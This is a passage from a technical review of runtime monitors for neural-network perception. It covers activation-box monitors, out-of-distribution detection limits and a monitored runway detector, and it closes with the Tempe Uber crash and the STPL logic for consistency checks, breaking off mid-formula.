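An on/off pattern treats activations of 0.01 and 50 as the same. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses the activation values instead. For each class, its monitor records the minimum and maximum activation of every neuron in the watched layer over the correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, and the monitor accepts an output if the new image's activations lie inside a box for the predicted class. This works for any activation function, whereas on/off patterns need ReLU or a similar function.

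A single box per class can contain a lot of empty space. If half the training images of a class produce low activations and half produce high ones, the box also covers everything in between. Henzinger and colleagues therefore first use k-means, a standard algorithm, to group nearby activations into clusters, then draw one box around each cluster.

Boxes need little memory and are quick to check. A box stores two limits per neuron, however many training images were used to build it, and a check compares each activation with its limits. On MNIST, the box monitor took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 images while watching four layers, compared with 17 seconds for on/off patterns stored as decision diagrams for one layer. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, plus 159 seconds for clustering, while building the diagrams took 48 seconds. For a layer of 84 neurons, the decision diagrams exhausted the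 computer's 8 GB of memory.

More complicated shapes did not help. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which fit the data more tightly than boxes because they add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons. But boxes in four layers detected more unknown inputs than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. A monitor that covers several layers accepts an output only if every layer's activations are in a box.

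The monitor never rejects an image used to build it. If no further image of a known class could enlarge the boxes, the monitor would never reject a correct output. Every false alarm therefore means that the training data did not fully cover the class. To reduce false alarms, an engineer can collect more data or enlarge the boxes by a fixed percentage, but larger boxes also accept more unknown inputs.

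### From data to three verdicts

Wu and colleagues use boxes for both summaries in their three-verdict monitor, one set for correctly classified training images and one for misclassified ones. The verdict is "uncertain" where the two overlap. Their worked example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. It outputs class 1 if y₁ is larger and class 2 if y₂ is larger. The values in their table fit the formulas

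- y₁ = 0.78x₁ + 0.22x₂
- y₂ = 0.62x₁ + 0.38x₂

so the network outputs class 1 exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂. The training data are:

| True class | x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.078, 0.062 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.178, 0.162 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.690, 0.610 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.790, 0.710 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.25 | 0.289, 0.281 | **1** |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.35 | 0.389, 0.381 | **1** |
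| 2 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.566, 0.614 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.666, 0.714 | 2 |

(Wu and colleagues print 0.222 instead of 0.178 in the second row, apparently by mistake. The verdicts below are the same with either number.)

The monitor for class 1 uses the first six rows, where the network outputs class 1. It is correct in four of them, and those four points form two clusters, one low and one high. The two errors form a third cluster. The tightest boxes around the clusters are:

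- low correct box: y₁ from 0.078 to 0.178, y₂ from 0.062 to 0.162
- high correct box: y₁ from 0.690 to 0.790, y₂ from 0.610 to 0.710
- error box: y₁ from 0.289 to 0.389, y₂ from 0.281 to 0.381

For a new input (0.15, 0.1), the network computes y₁ = 0.139 and y₂ = 0.131 and outputs class 1. The point (y₁, y₂) lies inside the low correct box and outside the error box, so the monitor accepts the output. For a second new input, (0.6, 0.5), the network computes y₁ = 0.578 and y₂ = 0.562 and again outputs class 1. This point lies in none of the three boxes, so the monitor rejects the output. Wu and colleagues don't give the true class of either input, and the monitor doesn't use it.

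The monitor cannot return "uncertain" here, because the correct boxes do not overlap the error box. Without clustering, a single box around all four correct points would run from 0.078 to 0.790 in y₁ and from 0.062 to 0.710 in y₂, and would contain the whole error box. The input (0.35, 0.3), which gives y₁ = 0.339 and y₂ = 0.331, would fall in both boxes and receive the verdict "uncertain". The input (0.6, 0.5), which the clustered monitor rejected, would be accepted.

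An error box can only turn some acceptances into "uncertain", because the monitor rejects any point outside the correct boxes, whether or not it is in an error box. Once the boxes are tight enough not to overlap, the monitor gives the same verdicts as one without error boxes. Wu and colleagues use the "uncertain" verdict mainly as a diagnostic. Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate the classes well.

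### How tight the boxes should be

To choose the number of clusters, an engineer needs to know how much empty space the boxes still contain. Wu and colleagues measure this by dividing the single large box around all n points into a grid, with n equal parts along each side. The clustering coverage is the share of grid cells that the smaller boxes touch.

The example has five points in two clusters, the first with (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), and the second with (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single large box around all five points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second, and a grid divides it into 5 × 5 = 25 cells. A box around the first cluster touches 4 cells and a box around the second touches 3, so the coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. The two small boxes therefore leave out 72% of the cells that the large box would have accepted.

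A layer of 40 neurons and a few thousand images would produce far too many cells to list, so the calculation computes the number of cells in each box from the box's limits. It subtracts only overlaps between pairs of boxes, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the coverage. In the MNIST experiments, the two bounds differed by less than one part in a thousand.

Coverage can be too low. In the extreme case, each cluster contains one image, and the monitor accepts only activations identical to recorded ones. A threshold τ between 0 and 1 controls the number of clusters. The algorithm starts with one cluster and keeps adding clusters until the next one would reduce the spread of points around their cluster centres by a fraction smaller than τ. A small τ therefore produces many small boxes.

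Wu and colleagues tested 12 values of τ on four layers and ten classes, which makes 480 monitors. The network had a test accuracy of 99.24% on MNIST. As known inputs they used the 10,000 MNIST test images, and as unknown inputs 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They present the outcomes in charts, in which the following trends are visible for monitors on the output layer:

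- False alarms on digits were few at most settings. The number of digits correctly accepted fell only when τ was very small, usually below 0.1.
- Misses were very common while the boxes were coarse. Shrinking the boxes reduced them greatly for some digits, but for 3, 5, 6 and 9 the setting made no difference.
- Uncertain verdicts were absent for most digits, or disappeared when τ was small.

Wu and colleagues caution that uncertain verdicts can also disappear because the boxes are too small to be useful. They had few errors from which to build error boxes, since a training accuracy of 99.76% leaves about 144 misclassified images out of 60,000, spread over ten classes.

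The best layer to monitor also varied. It was the output layer for the digit network, but usually the fourth layer from the end for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Wu and colleagues found no general rule for predicting the best layer and recommend a separate τ for each class and layer. Engineers therefore have to find good settings by experiment, a search that *Monitizer* (2024) automates.

### Familiar activations and wrong answers

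Even a well-tuned monitor of this kind cannot establish that an output is correct. A box contains the recorded activations of one class, but also infinitely many points that no training image produced. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box may come from an image of another class, although a point outside is certainly not among the recorded activations. In the example above, the monitor would accept the input (0.15, 0.1) even if its true class were 2. The same problem occurs with real images. At γ = 2, the on/off monitor accepted 100 errors because each produced a pattern close to one recorded for the wrong class.

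The experiment by Wu and colleagues provides little evidence about such errors. With an accuracy of 99.24%, the network misclassified 76 of the 10,000 digits, so about 99% of the cases that the monitor should have rejected were pictures of clothing. A monitor that rejected all the clothing but none of the misclassified digits would still have caught more than 99% of these cases. The experiment measures the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and clothes are easy ones for a digit classifier because they look nothing like digits. The coarse boxes still missed many of them, which is a bad sign for harder cases.

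In a harder test, researchers train a network on some of the digits and use the others as unknown inputs. Henzinger and colleagues tested their boxes this way, and later work on monitors that learn new classes reports numerical results for the same kind of test.

### Monitors that learn new classes

A fixed monitor keeps rejecting a new kind of object no matter how often it appears. In *Into the Unknown*, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020) have a person provide the true class each time the monitor raises an alarm, and use these labels to update both the monitor and the network.

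The monitor replaces the box's yes-or-no test with a distance that expresses degrees of unfamiliarity. For each neuron, it takes the difference between the new activation and the centre of the cluster, and divides it by half the width of the box in that dimension. The largest result over all neurons is the distance to the cluster. The monitor then compares the smallest distance to any cluster of the chosen class with a threshold, initially 1. In the example from Wu and colleagues, the low correct box has its centre at (0.128, 0.112) and a half-width of 0.05 in each direction. The accepted point (0.139, 0.131) is at a distance of 0.019/0.05 = 0.38. The rejected point (0.578, 0.562) is closest to the high correct box, at a distance of 3.24.

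What happens after an alarm depends on the person's answer:

1. If the network was right, the alarm was false. The monitor does not react to a single false alarm. Once fewer than 90% of its alarms are correct, it moves the cluster centres to take in the new data and raises the threshold. The new threshold is d* + (d − d*) · s*/s, where d* is the old threshold, d the distance of the rejected point, s the number of labelled images of that class so far, and s* a fixed target number. With d* = 1, d = 1.6, s* = 300 and s = 600, the threshold rises to 1.3.
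2. If the network was wrong, the image goes into a collection for its true class. When a new class has s* images, the system replaces the network's output layer with a larger one and retrains the network on the extended data. It then builds clusters for the new class. It also retrains if the network's measured precision falls below 95% of its original value.

The retrained network only assists the monitor. Lukina and colleagues do not intend it to replace the original, which continues to supply the classifications.

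The experiments used five image collections, each time starting with a network trained on about half the classes. The other classes appeared in the stream of inputs, and the number of questions to the person was limited, for example to 3,000 for MNIST. The table compares three monitors by precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The "confidence" monitor uses only the network's output and raises an alarm when the top score, converted to a probability, is below 0.9. The last two columns give the accuracy of the network that learned the new classes during operation and of one trained on all classes from the start.

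| Images | Box | Confidence | Distance | Accuracy, learned in operation | Accuracy, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| German traffic signs | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

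The plain box monitor was less precise than the much simpler confidence monitor on three of the five collections. On Fashion-MNIST it was barely more precise than a monitor that raised alarms at random, which scored 0.50. The distance monitor was the most precise on every collection except the traffic signs. These numbers cover only the alarms, so they don't include the unknown images each monitor missed.

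The conditions were also favourable. At the start, half of all inputs came from unknown classes, so even random alarms were often correct. The same monitor would have lower precision where new objects are rare, a case Lukina and colleagues leave to future work. They also assume that someone who knows the right answer is immediately available, which they note may not be true for medical images. Updates took from under a minute to several minutes in most cases, but rebuilding the monitor for CIFAR-10 took about 41 minutes.

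### Larger networks and object detectors

The networks in these experiments are small, and the monitors check at most a few hundred neurons per layer. In larger networks, a strict box can reject too many ordinary images, because a single value outside its range is enough for rejection. For example, if a monitor checks 1,000 independent values, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside its range on an ordinary image, the monitor will reject 63% of ordinary images.

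In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) solve this by counting the values that fall outside each box. Their score is the lowest count among the chosen class's boxes, and the engineer sets a threshold on it. They also adapt the boxes to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Such a network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel. A box over every point in the map would make the score sensitive to small shifts in an object's position. The monitor therefore records only the lowest activation in each channel, the highest, and the share of positions where the activation is positive. It forms the clusters from these shares alone, because clustering works poorly with too many dimensions, and then draws the boxes around all the recorded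 numbers. Yahiaoui and colleagues report robust separation of familiar and unfamiliar images on image-classification benchmarks.

Other researchers have applied activation monitors to much larger models. *Prophecy* (2025) learns decision-tree rules over activations and uses them to label each new output "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". In one case, it was applied to a large version of CLIP, OpenAI's model that links images and text. This version has 263,168 activations per image, over a thousand times the practical limit for decision diagrams, though the task was only to tell cars from trucks in 5,173 images. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies boxes to language models to filter out inputs unlike those used in fine-tuning. It monitors only the small extra layers that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds to a model.

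Object detectors pose a different difficulty, because a detector that misses a pedestrian may produce no detection to check, whereas a classifier always outputs a class whose boxes the monitor can look up. *TRIM* (2026) reviews monitors that look for missed objects in the activations for the whole scene. For camera-based detectors, removing some activations and reducing others to on/off values improved the results. For detectors that use laser scans, early layers were more informative than late ones, probably because their finer spatial detail suits the sparse points. The monitors of Cheng and Henzinger and their colleagues rest on the opposite assumption, that the most useful information is near the output.

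A box monitor that checks each detection separately cannot catch objects the detector misses. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a box monitor to check the activations behind each runway that a detector reports in an aircraft's camera image, and combines it with two other monitors that examine the image itself.

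## A runway detector monitored for operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

An aircraft that lands by camera must find the runway in each image before it can calculate its own position. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, studies a neural network that draws a rectangle around the runway. Three monitors check whether its output can be trusted. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude (how it is tilted and turned) with fixed limits, the second examines the camera image, and the third is a box monitor of the network's activations. Such monitors come from separate research communities, and the paper tests all three on the same images with the same measures so they can be compared.

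### Three properties

The ODD monitor, which uses the fixed limits, checks that the aircraft is inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers designed the component. The idea comes from self-driving cars, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. The ODD of the runway detector has four conditions. The runway has the usual painted markings, the aircraft is in the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible in the image, and the landing takes place in clear daylight. The approach cone sets limits on six quantities:

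| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

At 3 nautical miles (5.6 km), the two path angles leave a window roughly 155 m high and 780 m wide.

The image monitor checks that the image is not out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that it resembles the images used in training. The box monitor is meant to check that the image lies within the model scope, the set of inputs on which this particular network is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write the model scope as

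D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the ground truth. A program can check the approach cone directly with other sensors. It cannot check the model scope directly, because Ω(x) is exactly what is missing at run time.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside the model scope, meaning those the model gets wrong, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is only a substitute for this. They brightened the test images of a classifier for small colour photographs. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is unclear at which factor an image becomes OOD. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct outputs for each wrong one. The classifier still recognised a cat at factor 4 but misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog,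 so an input's familiarity does not determine whether the output is correct.

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss errors of the second sort. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the training distribution. They tested it on 27 sets of OOD images, with two networks for each. In the 18 tests where the OOD images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse on images with changes such as blur, and on adversarial images.

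These shares depend heavily on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose the classifier above gets 630 of 10,000 ordinary images wrong, and also processes 10,000 images of unknown classes, all of which it must get wrong. The perfect detector misses the 630 errors on ordinary images, which are 6% of all errors. With only 1,000 images of unknown classes, the same 630 would be 39% of all errors.

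### How the monitors work

The ODD monitor compares each of the six quantities with its limits. A yaw of 12°, for example, is outside the limits, so the monitor rejects the image regardless of what it shows. Signal temporal logic can express this kind of rule about measured quantities. But the monitor covers only the approach cone. It doesn't check for clear daylight because the image collection has no records of weather or lighting.

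The image monitor follows a design that Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, developed for a drone. It reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels.
- Saturation is the average strength of their colours.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, it is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8.
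- The edge measure is the share of pixels where a filter finds an abrupt change in brightness.

An image with half its pixels black and half white has a brightness of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.125. A uniformly grey image can have the same brightness, but its entropy is 0. Dario and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each statistic's values in the training images and cut off the extremes, for example at 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four statistics is outside its range.

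This method treats each statistic separately, so an image with an unusual combination of ordinary values passes. Torens and colleagues also describe a version that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the statistics vary together.

Like the box monitors for classifiers, this one uses boxes around the values that correct detections produce in the detector's last layer. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out incorrect outputs when building the boxes raised the average share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

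Dario and colleagues use "OOD detector" only for monitors that read just the input and its associated data. They exclude box monitors, which many researchers would call OOD detectors, because an unusual activation can come either from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary image incorrectly. Guérin and colleagues had instead used "OOD" and "model scope" to name two ways of evaluating a monitor, since the same monitor can be evaluated either way.

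The three monitors work in series. The ODD and image monitors run before the network, so the system does not have to process an image that either of them rejects. The box monitor needs the network's activations, so it runs last.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare the monitors, Dario and colleagues use three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their general form, the measures are averages over everything that can happen in the ODD:

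- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = progress of the mission without the monitor − progress with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. An engineer can weight errors differently, since missing a pedestrian on the road is worse than missing one on the pavement. The safety gain is negative if the monitor's wrong rejections create more danger than its correct ones remove.

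Dario and colleagues simplify this to counting images. The safety gain is the share of all images that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted, and the availability cost is the share that the detector got right and the monitor rejected. This version assumes that a wrong rejection never reduces safety, which is a strong assumption for an aircraft about to touch down.

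An image counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or reports one in the wrong place. A rectangle counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true one, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.7. If the detector's rectangle is the right size but is shifted sideways by a tenth of its width and upwards by a tenth of its height, the two share 81% of one rectangle's area and together cover 119% of it. That gives 0.68, so the image counts as wrong, though it would count as correct under the more common threshold of 0.5.

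### The test on 2,212 images

The test images are synthetic views of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training, with one runway in each image. The detector got 20.2% of them wrong. (This figure does not quite fit the detector's reported recall of 0.781, which implies that it failed to locate the runway in at least 21.9% of the images. The paper does not explain the difference.)

The results in the table are percentages of all images, except for the error rate, which is a percentage of the accepted images. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

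| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct images rejected (availability cost) | Error rate among accepted images | Errors that random rejection would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 | 3.9 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| ODD and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 5.6 |
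| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they reject 9.7 + 31.1 = 40.8% of all images to do so. The detector is still wrong on 10.5% of all images without being caught, so the error rate among the 59.2% that are accepted is 10.5/59.2, or about 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would, on average, catch 40.8% of the errors, or 8.2% of all images. The three monitors catch 9.7%, only 1.5 percentage points more.

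The box monitor provides most of the benefit. It caught about 88 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would catch about 47. The ODD monitor caught about 102, compared with 92 at random, and the image monitor caught about 91, compared with 85. The number caught at random would typically vary by seven or eight, so this test doesn't show that either of these two monitors does better than random rejection. The true uncertainty is larger, because many images show the same runway.

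Adding the image monitor to the ODD and box monitors brings no measurable benefit. It rejects another 13.1% of all images, and 17.6% of these are errors (2.3% of all images). The error rate was the same among the images that the other two monitors had accepted.

Dario and colleagues see evidence that the monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain of 9.7 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, 12.7 points. This evidence is weak, because if each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, their combined gain would be 10.2 points, slightly more than the actual gain. They acknowledge that the loss of availability is too great for a safety-critical system.

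### Corrupted images

The image monitor should do better when something is wrong with the image itself. Dario and colleagues altered all the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, and left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not react. The table shows five of the 15 conditions, again in percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | Image monitor rejects | Errors it catches | Box monitor rejects | Errors it catches |
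|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 40.0 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Severe brightness | 60.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 |
| Light Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 99.8 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 3.9 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 100 | 81.6 | 13.2 | 4.7 |

Under Gaussian noise, a grainy pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor, the image monitor caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly every image. The detector was correct on 68% of the images with light noise, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. Across all 15 conditions, the monitor caught at most about one point more than random rejection would. Under medium frosted blur, it caught 6.0 points, compared with 7.5 for random rejection.

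But this comparison understates the image monitor's usefulness, because the monitor is meant to separate corrupted images from ordinary ones and each condition contains only one kind. Suppose half the images are ordinary and half have severe noise. By the published figures, the detector would be wrong on 50.9% of this mixture. The monitor would reject 60% of the images, including all the noisy ones, and the detector would be wrong on 19.9% of the rest. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare, but the monitor also rejects images under ordinary conditions. Those that the detector would have handled correctly make up 15% of all ordinary images.

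Under severe noise, the box monitor catches only 4.7 of 81.6 points, fewer than the 10.8 that rejecting the same share at random would catch. This is probably because the detector often finds no runway in a noisy image, so the box monitor has no detection to check. Dario and colleagues conclude that an image monitor should run first to remove clearly corrupted images.

### Where the limits of the ODD come from

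In the runway test, the ODD monitor rejected about a fifth of the images. The detector was wrong on 22.4% of the rejected images and 19.6% of the rest, so it worked almost as well outside its approach cone as inside.

Torens and colleagues found a much larger difference with their drone. Its network looks for people on the ground, so that an air taxi can abort a landing if someone is in the way. The ODD covers heights from 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of vertical, and a set of permitted flight areas. Height matters because a person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels. The team made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins, and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand:

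| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct (precision) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Share of people found (recall) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The flights explain much of this improvement. Six of the twelve were planned to be outside the ODD, for example at a height of 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°. The runway images did not include such deliberate extremes. Torens and colleagues do not report how many of the 587 images the limits excluded, so readers cannot calculate how much the monitor reduces availability or compare it with random rejection. The result shows that the detector performs poorly far outside its limits, but not that the limits are set correctly.

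Engineers choose these limits, and their data may not match them. Torens and colleagues based theirs on the available training data and engineering judgement. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of their 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the approach cone, although the collection was made for runway detection during landing. They discarded the rest before training. Otherwise, about a third of the images that the image monitor used as its reference for familiar inputs would have been outside the ODD. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead describes how to use observations of the system to learn a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

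EASA's guidance, as quoted by Torens and colleagues, calls for monitoring both the range and the distribution of a component's inputs. For the distribution, they tested the four image statistics on one simulated fault, three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The tape hardly changed brightness, saturation or entropy. But the edge measure was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so a threshold between the two would have separated all the images. This method can detect a fault only if the fault changes one of the monitored statistics.

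### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor cannot detect a change that leaves everything it measures the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such changes exist for any monitor that measures a single statistic of the input. The image monitor measures four statistics but has the same weakness. If someone mounts the camera upside down, every image has the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edge measure as before, so the image monitor cannot detect the fault.

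Reading the whole image removes this blind spot, but a detector must still learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can approach the best possible detector as its training data grows. They prove that no algorithm can do so for all distributions, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and that under some conditions it is impossible even without overlap. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere, but find that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images.

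*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker definition of learning, which sets no limit on the number of examples needed. A lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many boundaries. Detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by a gap wider than some known distance τ. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example, since none of those can be unfamiliar. Such a gap may well exist between pictures of digits and pictures of shoes, but probably not between runway images in clear air and in fog, because fog thickens gradually.

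Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods using a network's activations confuse distance from the training activations with being OOD, and that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. This supports Dario and colleagues' decision to judge the box monitor by the detector's errors rather than by whether inputs are OOD.

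An engineer cannot always correct a monitor's threshold by watching it in operation. The image monitor rejected 19.1% of the ordinary test images. Each of its four ranges leaves out 1% of the training images at each end, so it would reject at most 8% of images like those in training. An engineer might therefore want to widen the ranges, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data is not always enough to determine whether widening them is right.

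Suppose a monitor scores each input for unfamiliarity and rejects the highest-scoring 5% of familiar inputs, but in operation it starts to reject 14.5% of all inputs. The familiar inputs may have changed harmlessly and now score higher. Alternatively, 10% of the inputs may be unfamiliar, with scores like those of the highest-scoring 5% of familiar ones, which gives 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The distribution of scores can be exactly the same in both cases, so someone has to label some of the rejected inputs to find out which applies. Raising the threshold until the monitor again rejects 5% of all inputs is the right correction if the familiar inputs have changed harmlessly. If 10% of the inputs are unfamiliar, the monitor will then catch only 5/14.5, or about 34%, of them.

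## Object detectors monitored for consistency over time and space

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her. A monitor could have detected these changes without knowing what she was, because the same object cannot be a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next.

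Consistency monitors check, without ground truth, that a detector's successive outputs agree with each other and with basic physics. The monitors for the runway detector instead check each image separately.

### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

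| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
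| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in one. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static. It never predicted that the woman would cross the road, although her successive positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

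The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because it was concerned about false alarms. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the system only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

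Suppose a monitor had required each object to keep its class. If "other" counts as a class, the first violation came 5.2 seconds before impact. If "other" means only that the software has not yet classified the object, the first violation came at 2.6 seconds, when the class changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle". By calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was then about 50 m from the point of impact. Within its designers' limits on automatic braking, it needed about 42 m to stop, so it could have stopped in time only by braking at once. However, a car that brakes hard at every change of class might often brake unnecessarily.

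A stable classification alone would not have been enough. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If the software had classified the woman as "other" throughout, it would have satisfied the rule while still treating her as static.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, so the predicted path depends less on a consistent classification. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

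### A changing number of objects

The rule that an object must keep its class is hard to write in the temporal logics used for program events or speeds. Signal temporal logic needs a fixed list of signals, such as the class and confidence of each object, but the number of objects changes from frame to frame. In six successive frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector reported 4, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 objects. The third object in one frame may also be a different physical object from the third in the next.

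In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out that such logics can describe a fixed number of objects per frame but not an arbitrary number. The logics also cannot express comparisons between objects in different frames, which consistency rules require.

Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018. It treats each frame as a set of objects, each with a class, a confidence and an identifier. A formula can apply to every object in the set or to at least one. The identifier comes from a tracker, a separate program that determines which detections in successive frames belong to the same object.

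Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extend TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). STPL adds operations on the bounding boxes that a detector draws around objects, such as their intersection, union and area. With a slightly simplified notation, the main elements are:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
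| ∀a | for every object a in the current frame |
| ∃a | for at least one object a in the current frame |
| a@x | choose object a and store the current frame as x |
| frame − x | the number of frames since x |
| C(a), P(a) | the class of a, and the detector's confidence in it |
| a = b | a and b have the same identifier |
| box(a) ∩ box(b) | the region that the two boxes share |

Storing a frame as x is called freezing. It fixes the values of a chosen object so that a later part of the formula can compare them with new ones. If an engineer writes ∀a@x, C(a) continues to mean the class that a had in frame x. Without the @x, C(a) would mean the class of a in whichever frame the monitor had reached, so comparing it with the current class would never reveal a change.

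### One rule on three frames

Take the rule that an object detected with a confidence above 0.8 must neither vanish nor change class in the next two frames. As a formula, this is

G ∀a@x ( P(a) > 0.8 → G ( 1 ≤ frame − x ≤ 2 → ∃b ( b = a and C(b) = C(a) ) ) )

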